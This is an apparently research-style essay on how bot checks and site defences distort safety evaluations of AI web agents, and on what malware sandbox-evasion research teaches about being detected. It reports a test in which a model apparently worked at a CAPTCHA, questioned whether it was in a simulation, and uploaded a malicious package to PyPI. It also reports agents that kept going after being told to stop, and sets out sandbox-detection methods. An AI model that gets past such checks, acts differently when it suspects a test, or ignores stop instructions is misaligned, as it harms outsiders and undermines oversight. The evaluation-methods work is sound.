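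The model couldn't get past the CAPTCHA for a long time, as Capelouto (2026) also reported in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript are about the CAPTCHA, and the model often wrote about whether it was still in a simulation. It eventually uploaded the package.

This is weak evidence that the CAPTCHA caused the doubts. The model was supposed to be in an artificial environment, so it had reason to wonder anyway, and there is no matching transcript without a CAPTCHA. If a check does raise suspicion, it could make the model behave more or less safely, as with test awareness in general. An evaluator can at least compare what the model wrote before and after the challenge page.

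### Refusal, inability and rejection

Much of the distortion comes from using a single label, such as "blocked" or "failed", for several causes. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) divides a browser agent into three layers: the model that reads the page and decides, the software that carries out its clicks, and the browser and account that the site sees. A failure at a bot check can start in any layer. In the paper's experiments, changing the browser environment without retraining the model got some rejected agents through the check. Their earlier rejections could not have been refusals on principle, and a more skilful model would not have avoided them.

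Many modern checks score the visitor in the background and admit or reject it without showing a puzzle, so the model has nothing to solve or decline. A transcript that ends at such a check contains no information about the model's policy on human checks, let alone on fraud.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, all three layers caused failures. Claude's refusals were decisions by the model, while Browser Use failed to carry out a click. ChatGPT's agent waited at a Cloudflare check that never finished, probably because of details that its browser sent. The refusals did not reflect a fixed rule of the product, since Claude's extension got past the same CAPTCHA with one of its two models. To learn how an agent treats human checks, an evaluator would need to count refusals over many attempts.

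*When Bots Take the Bait*, a test of deceptive web pages, also sorts failed attacks by cause, but its label "block" refers to an unresponsive page element, not a bot check. Attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average. Excluding failures that weren't refusals raises the rate to about 74%. The correction varies by product, because refusals made up 63% of the failures for Browser Use and 85% for LiteWebAgent.

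The same study copied 26 real websites to a local server and planted its deceptive pop-ups there. The attack success rate was 12.4% lower than on the simple pages built for the main test. According to the logs, this was because agents went to other sites or clicked the wrong thing, and LiteWebAgent often crashed when it tried to print a page containing a character such as the pound sign. Without those failures, the success rate was again above 70%. A grader who looked only at outcomes would have counted LiteWebAgent's crashes as resistance to the attacks.

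Zhi and colleagues are stricter and exclude such runs from the count. They record blocking by the provider, empty responses and infrastructure failures separately, not as successful defences. The provider is presumably the company that serves the model, whose filters may refuse a request before the model answers. If so, the exclusion makes sense for a study of how models handle misplaced results, but a company that sells the model with the filter would want to know how often the filter helped.

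Both studies end up with something close to an attempt rate, and both assume that the missing runs resemble the rest. Sorting the missing runs by cause makes that assumption easier to judge. A crash over a currency symbol probably has little to do with whether the agent would have obeyed the pop-up. The assumption is more doubtful for timeouts, because an agent that hesitates over a suspicious request may also be slow. It is even more doubtful for blocks by a site's fraud defences, which may be reacting to the behaviour being tested.

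### Site defences in the real world

Site defences belong in a measure of system risk, meaning the harm that the agent, its users and the sites produce together, if the agent will also meet those defences in deployment. A shop that blocks a fraudulent payment prevents that fraud even if the agent was willing to commit it. People use agents on an internet full of fraud checks, so an evaluator who removes the effect of these checks from the result could overstate system risk.

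Blocked runs do not belong in an estimate of the agent's disposition, and users' agents may face different defences from those in the test. An evaluator can use the three factors to adjust for this. In the example with 200 runs, the attempt rate was 25% among runs that reached the payment form. If the shop lets 95% of real users' agents through to the form and accepts every payment, the harm rate in deployment is about 24%. If it lets only 40% through, the rate is 10%. Both figures assume that the blocked tasks resemble the rest and that the agent chooses in the same way in deployment, but the evaluator can at least state those assumptions. Reporting only the 17.5% figure leaves unstated the assumption that users' agents will be blocked exactly as often as the agent was in the test.

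A fraudster can also try more than once. Suppose a shop's check blocks 90% of visits and the agent always pays when it gets through. A test with one visit per run would find a harm rate of 10%. If visits were independent, a fraudster who made 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one purchase. That figure is probably too high for a single shop, which would notice the repeated visits and close the account, but the fraudster could also go to other shops. A check that blocks most single runs may therefore protect much less against someone who repeatedly uses a willing agent.

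Defences also change while the agent stays the same. A shop can relax its rules because it is losing customers, or add a popular agent to an approved list, and a safety result that depended on those rules then stops being valid without warning. If the CAPTCHA on PyPI had held, nobody could have downloaded the malicious package, but the credit would have belonged to PyPI because Mythos 5 had already written the code and decided to publish it.

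## What should an evaluator do about blocked runs?

In the gift-card example, the shop stopped the agent before it reached the payment form in 60 of the 200 runs. The evaluator can count those runs as failures, leave them out, or change the test so that fewer runs are blocked. Changing the test might mean disguising the harness, arranging access with the shop, building a replica, or using ordinary devices and accounts. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A replica can show whether an agent is willing to pay with a stranger's card, but not how often a real shop would stop it.

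### Counting blocks as failures

An evaluator who counts every block as a failure doesn't have to judge what caused each one. The rule also suits a test of how often a product completes a job on the live web, if customers meet the same blocks. In a safety test, however, it makes the agent look safer than it is.

Evaluators have not agreed on a rule for blocked runs. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published results on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. For three of the results, the evaluators counted CAPTCHAs and rate limits as failures. For the other eight, they stated no rule. The number of tasks they left out also varied.

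| Evaluation | Tasks left out | CAPTCHAs and rate limits | Reported success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | none | not stated | 57 |
| Wilbur | none | failure | 53 |
| Agent-E | none | failure | 73.2 |
| Agent-E with automatic checking | none | failure | 81.2 |
| Runner H | not stated | not stated | 67 |
| Convergence | 3 | not stated | 82 |
| Project Mariner | not stated | not stated | 83.5 |
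| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | not stated | 85.8 |
| Operator | not stated | not stated | 87 |
| Browser Use | 55 | not stated | 89 |
| Project Mariner with tree search | not stated | not stated | 90.5 |

The best scores are only a few points apart, so how evaluators treat blocked runs could change their order. The table can't show whether it did, because the agents differ in age and design and the evaluators graded them differently.

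In their version of the benchmark, Akkil and colleagues let a person step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task requires. Testers may repeat a run only if something external clearly caused the failure, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an outage, not if the agent made a mistake or its software had a bug. The agent must also finish on the named site, so a gift card bought at another shop would count as a failed task, although a safety evaluator should still record it as fraud.

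OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% under these rules, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. The rule on blocks is very unlikely to explain the drop, because retries and human help would either raise a score or leave it unchanged. Akkil and colleagues had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones.

Human help fits some products better than others. A user watching an agent buy something online may well solve a CAPTCHA for it, but an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask. The site also tracks the helper's clicks, which may affect how it scores the rest of the visit.

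### Leaving out blocked sites

In *Back to Basics* (October 2026), Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues removed the sites that blocked them. They trained small web agents on single skills, such as setting a slider, and tested the agents on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

The evaluators removed three groups of tasks from WebVoyager: 48 that earlier evaluators had treated as impossible, 16 with outdated wording, and all 43 on the Cambridge Dictionary website. This left 536 tasks. In two full runs, 93% of attempts on the dictionary site ended with the agent reporting a Cloudflare check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other site. For Online-Mind2Web, the evaluators removed every site where at least half of the attempts ended with a reported block. This excluded nine sites and left 280 tasks.

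Pham-Dinh and colleagues fixed both sets once and used them for every agent they compared. They decided what to remove without considering whether an agent had solved a task. This is fairer than dropping blocked runs one at a time, which would leave each agent with a different set of tasks, perhaps an easier one for the agent that sites block most.

The team ran one agent on both the full and reduced sets. Its score rose from 60.3% to 69.2% on WebVoyager and from 25.7% to 26.1% on Online-Mind2Web. The paper warns that scores on the reduced sets are not comparable with results on the full sets. Blocks explain only part of the WebVoyager increase, because removing the dictionary's 43 tasks alone could have raised the score to 64.7% at most. The rest comes from removing the impossible and outdated tasks.

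The rule relies on what the agent reports in its final answer, so a shop that silently hid its gift cards would stay in the set. The removed sites also don't block every visit. Judging by the scores, the agent solved four of the 20 tasks removed from Online-Mind2Web. The bigger problem for a safety test is that the rule can remove relevant sites. The nine removed sites include Google Shopping and the retailers Target, CVS and Uniqlo, so a test of payment fraud that followed this rule would lose some of the places where people spend money.

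Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by reporting results both with and without the blocked runs. *Avenir-Web* reports 53.7% success on Online-Mind2Web, and in the agent's best run, sites blocked 31 of the 300 tasks before it could act. If both figures describe the same run, leaving out the 31 would raise the score to about 60%, ahead of the 58.3% that the paper lists for Operator. The paper doesn't say how many of Operator's tasks were blocked, so readers can't tell whether that lead would be real. In a safety test, the evaluator can also report the lowest and highest possible harm rates by counting all the blocked runs first as harmless and then as harmful.

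### The dispute over disguise

One argument for disguising the harness, so that its visits look like an ordinary user's, is that a rented server or an empty browser can change the page an agent gets. Hiding such differences would give the agent the same choice it faces in real use. Testers who refuse to disguise their agents may also get worse results in comparisons. *Avenir-Web* suggests that commercial agents such as ACT-1 may conceal more than its own agent does, but it offers no evidence.

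However, site owners who run automation checks have made it fairly clear that they don't want automated visitors, and disguising a test overrides their wishes. This is especially awkward when the test measures whether an agent respects limits. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs by themselves.

The disguise may also fail, as two agents' concealment modes did in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. A shop has reason to trust a visitor it catches in disguise less than one that admits to being a program, so the test could resemble the user's experience even less than it did before. Even a successful disguise can make a test less realistic. ChatGPT's agent, for example, signs its requests, so sites would not treat it the same way as a harness that passes for a person at home.

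The *Avenir-Web* team declined to use CAPTCHA-solving services or to mask what its browser declared, because it believed agents should stay within a site's security rules. Sites blocked 31 tasks at the start, and the agent stopped partway through others when it met CAPTCHAs, for instance while creating an account. However, the team did take steps to get around rate limits after sites had flagged its network addresses.

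Pham-Dinh and colleagues followed a different rule. They never solved a CAPTCHA or bypassed any other check, but their browser presented itself as an ordinary one and did not reveal that software was driving it. They also spaced out their visits to each site in Online-Mind2Web, because bot checks had become more frequent as requests from one address increased. Both teams could say they respected bot checks, but they measured their block rates under different conditions. A report of a block rate therefore needs to include what the harness declared about itself and how often it visited each site.

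Disguise looks most useful when the product runs in the user's own browser, but the evaluator can usually test such a product without disguise by installing it in an ordinary browser. For a model that has no product yet, nobody knows what a realistic disguise would imitate. Disguise is therefore of little use to a safety evaluator, even apart from the objection about consent.

### Arranging access with the site

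If the shop agrees to the test, an evaluator can use its real pages without deceiving anyone. The shop could exempt the test from its checks, cancel the orders afterwards and share its record of each visit. The evaluator could use that record to detect altered pages as well as blocks.

With agreed access, a site treats the evaluator's agent differently from other people's agents, so the test can measure what the agent does at the payment form but not how often it would otherwise get there. Such access is also hard to arrange widely, since an evaluator using Online-Mind2Web this way would have to negotiate with 136 sites. The sites that agreed might well be the ones most confident in their checkouts.

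### Signed identity for agents

Sites might not need a separate agreement with each evaluator if they could reliably tell who sent a program. They now rely mostly on network addresses and the names programs declare. *Web Bot Auth*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, points to limitations in these methods and suggests cryptographic identity instead.

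The company that operates an agent creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign parts of each request. The website looks up the published key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, so copying an agent's name is not enough to impersonate it.

By the second half of 2026, companies were using signatures that had not yet become a standard. Elimelech reports in a personal blog post, *web-bot-auth*, that the IETF working group began in October 2025 and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel can verify signatures. The group was active in September 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The main proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), dates from June. A later version by Meunier also defines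 how a website finds the signer's keys. TinyFish, a software vendor, described the June draft as an individual proposal that the group had not adopted. The group evidently missed the deadline for its specifications, which Elimelech gives as 30 April 2026.

A site can still refuse an agent that has a valid signature. TinyFish stresses that the site must use its own judgement even after confirming a visitor's identity. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for an IETF meeting, suggests how that judgement might work. Anti-abuse systems devote much of their effort to finding automation, so agents are "guilty by association" and will need special treatment to succeed. According to the slides, these systems are likely to keep a reputation for each agent operator, and bad behaviour by an operator's users would lower it.

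This explains why an evaluator may get different treatment even with the right model. Someone who gets the model from its developer and runs it in their own harness does not have the product's secret key. The shop receives requests from either an unsigned program or one signed by an unfamiliar operator, while the product has a record of past visits. Sites refused researchers who merely used the name of Anthropic's fetching service but readily served the service itself, which fits this explanation.

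Testing the finished product gives the evaluator the right signature, but a hundred fraudulent orders could damage the operator's reputation and lead shops to treat its customers worse. Google would like to track a separate reputation for each person or organisation behind the traffic, under a pseudonym, so that a few offenders don't harm everyone else. Shops could then treat the evaluator's visits differently from other customers' visits through the same product. Google also wants sites to distinguish between agents that different customers have built on one platform, even when they all use the same model.

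In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose an alternative that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a specific sender. If evaluators could get the same credentials as commercial products, sites could not single them out by identity, but might still recognise them by their browsers and behaviour.

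### Building a replica

An evaluator can test on a replica of the site, which removes the site's defences from the test and avoids defrauding real businesses. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) argue against testing on live sites. Live sites change their content, so an answer that was correct when someone wrote the task may be wrong a month later, and other researchers cannot reproduce the result. Anti-bot measures also interfere with automated tests and will probably become stricter. Archived pages are a poor substitute because an agent that leaves the recorded pages gets errors.

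TimeWarp consists of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. The shop has about 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and issues a confirmation code for each order, so a grader can verify that the agent bought something. Although the content and tasks are the same in every design, one vision model that worked from labelled screenshots completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the design. An evaluator who keeps testing on one copy of a shop may therefore misjudge how well the agent would do after the real shop's next redesign.

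Ishmam and Marino estimate that each of their sites cost about six times as much as a conventional replica, because each needed six working versions. Coding agents have made single versions cheaper to build. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built 65 linked websites in about a month, with a coding agent and six annotators who each worked eight hours a week. The sites record every request, and each run starts from the same state. Practice on these copies also improved the agent's scores on live sites, by about 6 points on WebVoyager and 12 on Online-Mind2Web compared with a planning step alone. These gains are evidence that skills carry over from replicas, but not that a refusal to commit fraud does, particularly if the model notices that it is in a copy.

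Another approach is to add everyday disturbances to a controlled test. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) paired each AndroidWorld task with one of 24 disturbances, such as changed text sizes, ignored taps, advertisements and security pop-ups. It then compared eight open-source agents with and without the disturbances.

An August 2026 paper reports that the agents lost between 13 and 36 percentage points, but that range is not fully reliable. The six GUI-Owl agents lost 13 to 25 points. The undisturbed scores for the two UI-TARS agents come from an earlier paper, so the 36-point loss reported for one of them compares results from two different tests. The other lost at most 12.6 points under any of the three types of disturbance, so its overall loss must have been below the reported minimum of 13.

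An evaluator can easily mistake a drop in ability for caution. One agent recorded and saved an audio clip without trouble in the undisturbed test. When a security pop-up interrupted the same task, the agent opened the phone's security settings, got stuck there and never finished the recording. If the task had involved a payment form, getting stuck before reaching it could have looked like safe behavior.

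Neither TimeWarp nor AndroidReality reproduces a live service's risk control. TimeWarp's shop has no customer history on which to base a trust score. The test schedules AndroidReality's security pop-up, whereas a bank's warning may depend on what the customer has done before. The agent can close the pop-up and continue, but it can't dismiss a low trust score that way. Liu and colleagues could add a simulated score to their test, but they would have to guess the rules real services use.

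### Using real devices and accounts

Using physical phones and established accounts means the test includes the real risk control. It does not guarantee normal treatment, and Xiaomi's team kept getting verification pages on its phones. Established accounts are also hard to replace, and a single fraudulent order may be enough for a shop to restrict one with six years of purchases. Borrowing accounts from volunteers would provide more, but would put the volunteers' money and reputations at risk.

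An evaluator can reduce that risk by splitting the test in two. In the first part, the evaluator runs the finished product on the live site from an ordinary device, with the harmless task of putting a gift card in the basket and stopping at the payment form. The share of runs that get to the form estimates the reach rate. In the second part, the evaluator gives the same model the fraudulent instruction on a replica of the site to measure the attempt rate. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper limit on the harm rate, because the shop might still reject some payments.

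This works only if the shop would treat a fraudulent visit the same as a harmless one until the payment form, and if the agent makes the same choice on the copy as it would on the original. Either assumption could be wrong, but the evaluator can examine them separately, and nobody has to send a stranger's card number to a real shop.

### Limits on live tests

The tests Anthropic described in September 2026 reached real outside systems, which is a warning for anyone planning a live test. The test that ended with Mythos 5's upload to PyPI harmed outsiders through a service that was never meant to be part of it.

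If the testers had applied Akkil and colleagues' rule on human help, a person might have quickly solved the CAPTCHA that blocked the model. The rule makes sense when the task is to find a lasagne recipe, but in a test of harmful behaviour, the site's check may be the last protection for people outside the test. For the same reason, testers should not automatically retry a blocked harmful run until it gets through.

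Software outside the agent's control should therefore end a live run with a harmful instruction when the agent is blocked. Telling the agent to stop is a weaker safeguard, since some agents in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* carried on after being told to stop at a block. *Avenir-Web*, which used everyday tasks, also reports that agents could produce harmful actions and that people had to check for them.

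The same outside software can restrict the agent to an agreed list of sites and block the final payment. These limits hide some of what would have happened next, such as how the shop's fraud check would have responded or what the agent would have done at a second shop. The software should therefore log each payment or visit it blocks, so that the evaluator can still count the attempt even though no order reaches the shop.

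## What does malware analysis teach about being detected?

For almost twenty years, malware analysts have worked with tests that malware can detect. They run a suspect program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does to files, settings and the network, because malware authors scramble their code and reading it is often not enough. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and, if it finds any, stops or does something harmless. An analyst who sees only that run may clear a program that later steals passwords.

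In malware analysis, the program being tested detects the test setup, whereas in an agent test the surrounding websites and apps detect it, and the agent may not notice. An analyst can copy a malware sample, run it repeatedly from the same starting state and take its code apart to find the check. An evaluator can do none of this with an online shop, which runs its checks on its own servers and keeps records of earlier visits. Malware authors write their checks to mislead analysts, while shops mostly want to stop bots. Deceiving malware is also uncontroversial, but a site owner can reasonably object to a disguised test harness.

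An uneventful run is hard to interpret for the same reason in both fields. Methods that work without any knowledge of the check also carry over well, while those that need access to the program's internals, or a reset of everything around it, do so poorly.

### Hiding the laboratory

Many sandboxes are virtual machines, software that looks like a complete computer to the programs running inside it. In 2007 Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that it is infeasible to prevent evasion by building a virtual machine that a determined opponent cannot tell from a real computer.

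Makers of virtual machines want ordinary software to run correctly and fast, and neither goal requires the machine to resemble a real computer. VMware's product, for example, always imitated the same old motherboard, so a virtual machine could have two modern AMD processors in an Intel board from the 1990s, a combination no one had ever sold. Makers could imitate more devices, but they would have to keep adding them for as long as new hardware came out.

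Timing is harder to fake. Some operations take longer on a virtual machine than on a real one, and others are faster. The maker can slow the machine's internal clock to hide delays, but the timings of all operations must then stay consistent with one another. Full consistency would require simulating the whole computer one processor cycle at a time, and simulators of that kind ran about 25,000 times slower than real hardware. The slower the simulation, the further its clock falls behind outside clocks, which a program with a network connection can always check. Hiding one difference therefore makes another larger, and some web agents' concealment modes backfired in a similar way.

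Garfinkel and colleagues had determined opponents in mind, but shops use whatever check they have bought and tolerate some bots to avoid turning away customers. The argument rules out a harness that no site could ever recognise, but a particular shop could still accept one for now.

Garfinkel and colleagues expected malware writers to lose interest in whether a machine was virtual. Companies were moving much of their work onto virtual machines, so malware that didn't run on them would soon miss many valuable targets.

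Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, found that this had partly happened. They ran 183,340 Windows programs, including a set of harmless ones for comparison, with a tool that recognises 53 publicly documented techniques and defeats each one, so that the program carries on and may try others. The share of malware using at least one technique rose from about 30% in 2016 to more than 40% in 2020. Over the same years, checks for virtual machines became less common, probably because many companies now run their servers on them. Tricks against debuggers, the tools analysts use to step through a program, became more common.

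These figures count techniques, not programs that changed their behaviour, and the tool would miss an unpublished technique. Some of the techniques also have innocent uses. For example, a harmless program may check how many processors a machine has to divide up its work. Maffia and colleagues found that four supposed evasion techniques are commonly used for legitimate purposes, and concluded that the presence of these techniques is not a reliable sign of evasion. Emulator checks in phone apps should be interpreted with the same caution, because they are more common in harmless apps than in malware.

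Shops may come to face the same incentive as malware authors. As more customers send agents to buy things, a shop that refuses everything automated will lose more sales, so shops could remove some of today's blocks. But a shop that can verify signatures could admit its customers' agents and still refuse an evaluator's harness, so the evaluator might not benefit.

### Running the same program in several places

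Analysts who cannot hide a sandbox can still run a program in two environments and compare what it does. The comparison can reveal evasion even if the analysts don't know how the program detects the sandbox. But programs also behave differently for other reasons.

Malware can behave differently on two systems even when it doesn't check for virtual machines. For *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues ran ten samples known not to make such checks on two systems with identical Windows installations. Five behaved differently on the second system, so an analyst who treated every difference as evasion would have been wrong about half the samples.

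To solve this, they recorded each request the program made to Windows on a reference machine, along with the result. When they ran the program again in the sandbox, they gave it the recorded results whenever it read a file, a setting, the time or data from the network. A program that gets the same inputs should do the same things, so any remaining difference in behaviour suggests that it detected something about the processor or its speed. With the recorded results, all ten samples behaved the same on both systems. The team then added six different checks for virtual machines to a well-known piece of malware, one at a time, and the method caught all six versions. The method can fail when a program detects both systems, because the program then behaves harmlessly on each.

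An evaluator could likewise record the pages that an ordinary customer gets and serve them to the agent. The agent would then see the gift card even if the shop hides it from programs. But as with archived websites, the agent would soon request a page that nobody had recorded.

Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011), in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, left the inputs alone and measured the ordinary variation instead. They used four sandboxes, which combined two monitoring systems with three Windows installations, and ran every sample three times in each. For each run, they listed the lasting changes the program made and the network addresses it contacted. The distance between two runs is the share of all the listed actions that occur in only one of them. For two sandboxes *i* and *j*, distance(*i*, *j*) is the largest distance between a run in one and a run in the other,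 and diameter(*i*) is the largest distance between two runs in sandbox *i*. The score takes the pair of sandboxes with the biggest excess:

score = max over all pairs of [distance(i, j) − max(diameter(i), diameter(j))]

Suppose a sample's runs differ by up to 0.2 within each sandbox and by up to 0.7 between two sandboxes. Its score is the difference, 0.5, which is above the study's threshold of 0.4, so the method flags it. If the runs within one sandbox differed by 0.6, the score would be 0.1 and the method would not flag the sample. PARALLAX subtracts a web page's ordinary variation in much the same way.

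Of 1,686 malware samples, 431 (26%) scored above the threshold for behaving differently across four sandboxes. That share would have looked much larger without subtracting the variation between runs in the same sandbox. About a quarter of the samples varied in this way, and 59% showed at least one lasting change that differed among the four sandboxes.

Because some pairs of sandboxes differed in only one respect, the results also point to causes.

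| Monitoring system | Windows installation | Samples that behaved differently (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 14.9 |
| Same | Different (three pairs) | 3.4, 7.2 and 8.2 |
| Different | Different (two pairs) | 18.0 and 19.8 |

The monitoring system mattered more than the Windows installation in this collection. If an evaluator changes the browser, network and account all at once and gets a different page, they learn much less about what caused the difference.

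A program can behave differently in two sandboxes without having recognised either one. While developing their method, Lindorfer and colleagues examined 185 samples by hand and found 43 that behaved differently in at least one sandbox. Of these, 23 were evading a monitoring system, and the other 20 reacted to ordinary features of the installation. Ten of those 20 needed a software package that only one sandbox had, and four failed on the German version of Windows because they expected English folder names. Ordinary differences in setup can also affect an agent test. If the test account has no saved delivery address, the agent may stop at a form that real customers with a saved address never see, even though the shop has not detected the test.

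### Bare hardware as the reference

Comparing sandboxes fails if the program recognises all of them, so at least one machine should be as similar as possible to a victim's computer. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) used physical computers with no monitoring software. It compared the disk before and after each run and captured network traffic from outside the machine. It compared the results with those from three sandboxes, each built on a different kind of emulation or virtualization.

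Running programs on the physical machine was more realistic but left the analysts with a less complete record. They could see which files a program left behind, but not which processes it had started or which changes it had made and then reversed. Evaluators face a similar trade-off when they choose between a live shop and a replica.

Kirat and colleagues list four reasons why a program may behave differently on two systems: it recognises one of them, it makes random choices, the installed software differs, or the outside world responds differently. To isolate the first cause, they installed the same basic software on every system, ran each sample on all of them at the same time, and ensured that identical network queries received identical answers. An evaluator can run an agent and an ordinary browser at the same time, but cannot make a live shop respond identically to both.

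The researchers tested their method on 111 samples they had confirmed as evasive and 119 they had found not to be. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, the method found only 40% of the evasive samples. At that threshold, it flagged 5,835 of 110,005 recent samples, or about 5%. That percentage is a poor estimate of how common evasion was, because the method missed most of the known cases and the team had selected samples that seemed likely to be interesting. The flagged samples do give analysts a list of programs that deserve a closer look.

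A comparison on Android shows how many failures have nothing to do with evasion. In *EMULATOR vs REAL PHONE*, Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer (2017) ran 2,444 apps, half malware and half harmless, for five minutes each on an emulator and on a physical phone. They gave the emulator contacts, pictures and realistic identifiers to make it look more like a phone in use.

| Apps | Ran successfully on the emulator | Ran successfully on the phone |
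|---|---|---|
| Malware (1,222) | 939 | 1,205 |
| Harmless (1,222) | 786 | 1,097 |

Overall, 71% of the apps ran successfully on the emulator and 94% on the phone. The harmless apps ran worse on the emulator than the malware did, so evasion by malware probably didn't cause most of the failures. A likelier explanation is that emulators imitate a phone's hardware incompletely, as Alzaylaee and colleagues point out. Some harmless apps may also check for emulators. The two devices ran different versions of Android, which could explain some of the gap, although the researchers considered this irrelevant to what they measured.

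A successful run could still be incomplete. The researchers recorded 209 apps loading processor-specific code on the phone but none on the emulator. An evaluator who checks only that an app opens on an emulator could overlook a missing function in the same way.

When the team first connected the physical phone through a slow USB port, only 480 of the harmless apps ran, fewer than on the emulator, because the larger ones timed out. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have concluded that emulators were better for testing harmless apps, when the slow connection had caused the failures.

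### Signs of ordinary use

Running a sandbox on bare hardware doesn't hide how little the computer has been used. Analysts reset it to the same clean state after every sample so that one infection doesn't affect the next test. This leaves the computer with hardly any browsing history, few temporary files and an almost empty error log. In *Spotless Sandboxes*, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) call these missing traces "wear and tear".

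They collected such traces from 270 computers in real use and from the sandboxes of 16 vendors. A simple classifier trained on half of the sandbox data could tell the remaining sandboxes from real computers with 92.86% accuracy, though with so few vendors that figure is only approximate. The true risk could be higher, because the researchers protected the owners' privacy by collecting mostly counts and leaving out the contents of files and messages, which malware could read.

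The invented history in a sandbox has to match the machine's apparent age, because many of the traces grow as a computer gets older. A machine that seems to be three years old but has only a week's worth of errors looks wrong. Miramirkhani and colleagues built statistical models of how much of each trace to expect at a given age, and sandbox operators could use these to make their machines look consistently old.

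Agent evaluators clear the browser between runs for much the same reason analysts wipe a sandbox. Making the machine look used would help evaluators only a little, because an online shop keeps the most important history on its own servers.

What counts as an ordinary computer also changes over time. In July 2026, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues reported in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* that sandboxes lack the AI software that newer computers often have. From the files of 284 open-source AI projects, they compiled 450 traces that such software leaves on a computer, such as folders, settings and supporting packages. In February 2026, they looked for these traces on seven sandbox platforms and on three Windows computers with AI tools installed. Twelve of the traces appeared only on the three Windows computers.

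They also tried 269 older checks, most of them for virtual machines. The checks found signs of a virtual machine slightly more often on the real computers (9.1% of checks on average) than in the sandboxes (1.9 to 7.6%), partly because Windows 11 now turns on some virtualization features by default. A program relying on these checks would therefore have had trouble telling a sandbox from a real computer, as Garfinkel and colleagues had expected.

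To confirm that the AI software caused the difference, Sui and colleagues started with a clean computer and installed AI tools and packages in 214 steps, measuring after each one. They searched for a longer list of about 4,100 AI traces, and the share they found rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the result of the older checks barely changed. Almost all the new traces were supporting packages, many of which were installed automatically with other software.

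The study does not show that malware could rely on this difference. All three reference computers had the same powerful hardware, and the researchers chose them because they had AI tools. Many victims have no such tools, so malware that attacked only computers with them would miss those victims. Sui and colleagues do not claim to have seen malware use these checks.

They also argue that imitating an AI user's computer takes more effort than spotting the imitation. When they planted fake traces, simple checks exposed four out of five, and the fifth was a leftover from a genuine installation. But an operator could install the real tools, as the researchers did in their experiment. The ongoing work would be keeping that software up to date on every sandbox. An unchanged sandbox that resembled a typical office computer in 2022 may stand out today, and the same can happen to a test harness that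 an evaluator reuses for years.

### What a harmless run is worth

Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 programs in a sandbox, and 500 of them are malicious. Of those 500, 200 recognise the sandbox and do nothing, while the other 300 misbehave. That leaves 700 uneventful runs, 200 of which (29%) came from malicious programs. A clean run therefore lowers the chance that a program is malicious from 50% to 29%, which is still too high to justify installing it.

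The value of a second sandbox depends on what it shares with the first. If it has the same features that the 200 malicious programs used to recognise the first, they will recognise it too. All 700 programs will then have two clean results, and 29% of them will still be malicious. If the second sandbox is different enough that recognising it is independent of recognising the first, and 40% of malicious programs recognise it, only 80 of the 200 will hide their behaviour again. The malicious share will then fall to 80 out of 580, or 14%.

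Malware sandboxes often have more in common than their operators realise. The four that Lindorfer and colleagues compared had different software, but all of them ran on versions of the same emulator and used a similar network. A program that recognised either would have behaved the same way in all four and received a low evasion score. The researchers planned to vary the network addresses, but some similarities come from precautions that every responsible laboratory takes. For example, a sandbox has to stop malware from sending spam, and some spam programs stopped working when they detected that analysts had diverted their messages. An evaluator who prevents an AI agent from making real payments may similarly reveal the test to the shop.

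Two agent harnesses can also agree on a wrong result because they share traits that the shop detects. If both run on rented servers with new accounts, the shop may hide its gift cards from both, and both will report that it sells none. A run from a customer's home computer that finds the gift cards would outweigh both reports, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether the network, the account or something else made the difference.

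Even a real computer represents only some users. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, a conference talk on a 2023 malware study, drew on data from 5.6 million computers worldwide and described samples that behave differently on different machines or at different times. A sandbox could match one victim's computer perfectly and still miss what the same program does on another's. An agent evaluator likewise has to decide which users a test should represent.

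## What does game anti-cheat teach about hidden and delayed responses?

Online game companies often hide their reaction to cheating from the player, much as malware hides its behaviour from the analyst. Their anti-cheat software looks for bots that play unattended and for people who use forbidden programs, such as ones that aim for them or show opponents through walls. The company may ban a player days after catching them, or leave them in the game and secretly change what they see. As in agent tests, the environment does the detecting. But game companies and the researchers who study them write about cheats rather than AI evaluations, so applying their experience to agents is an inference.

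### What anti-cheat software checks

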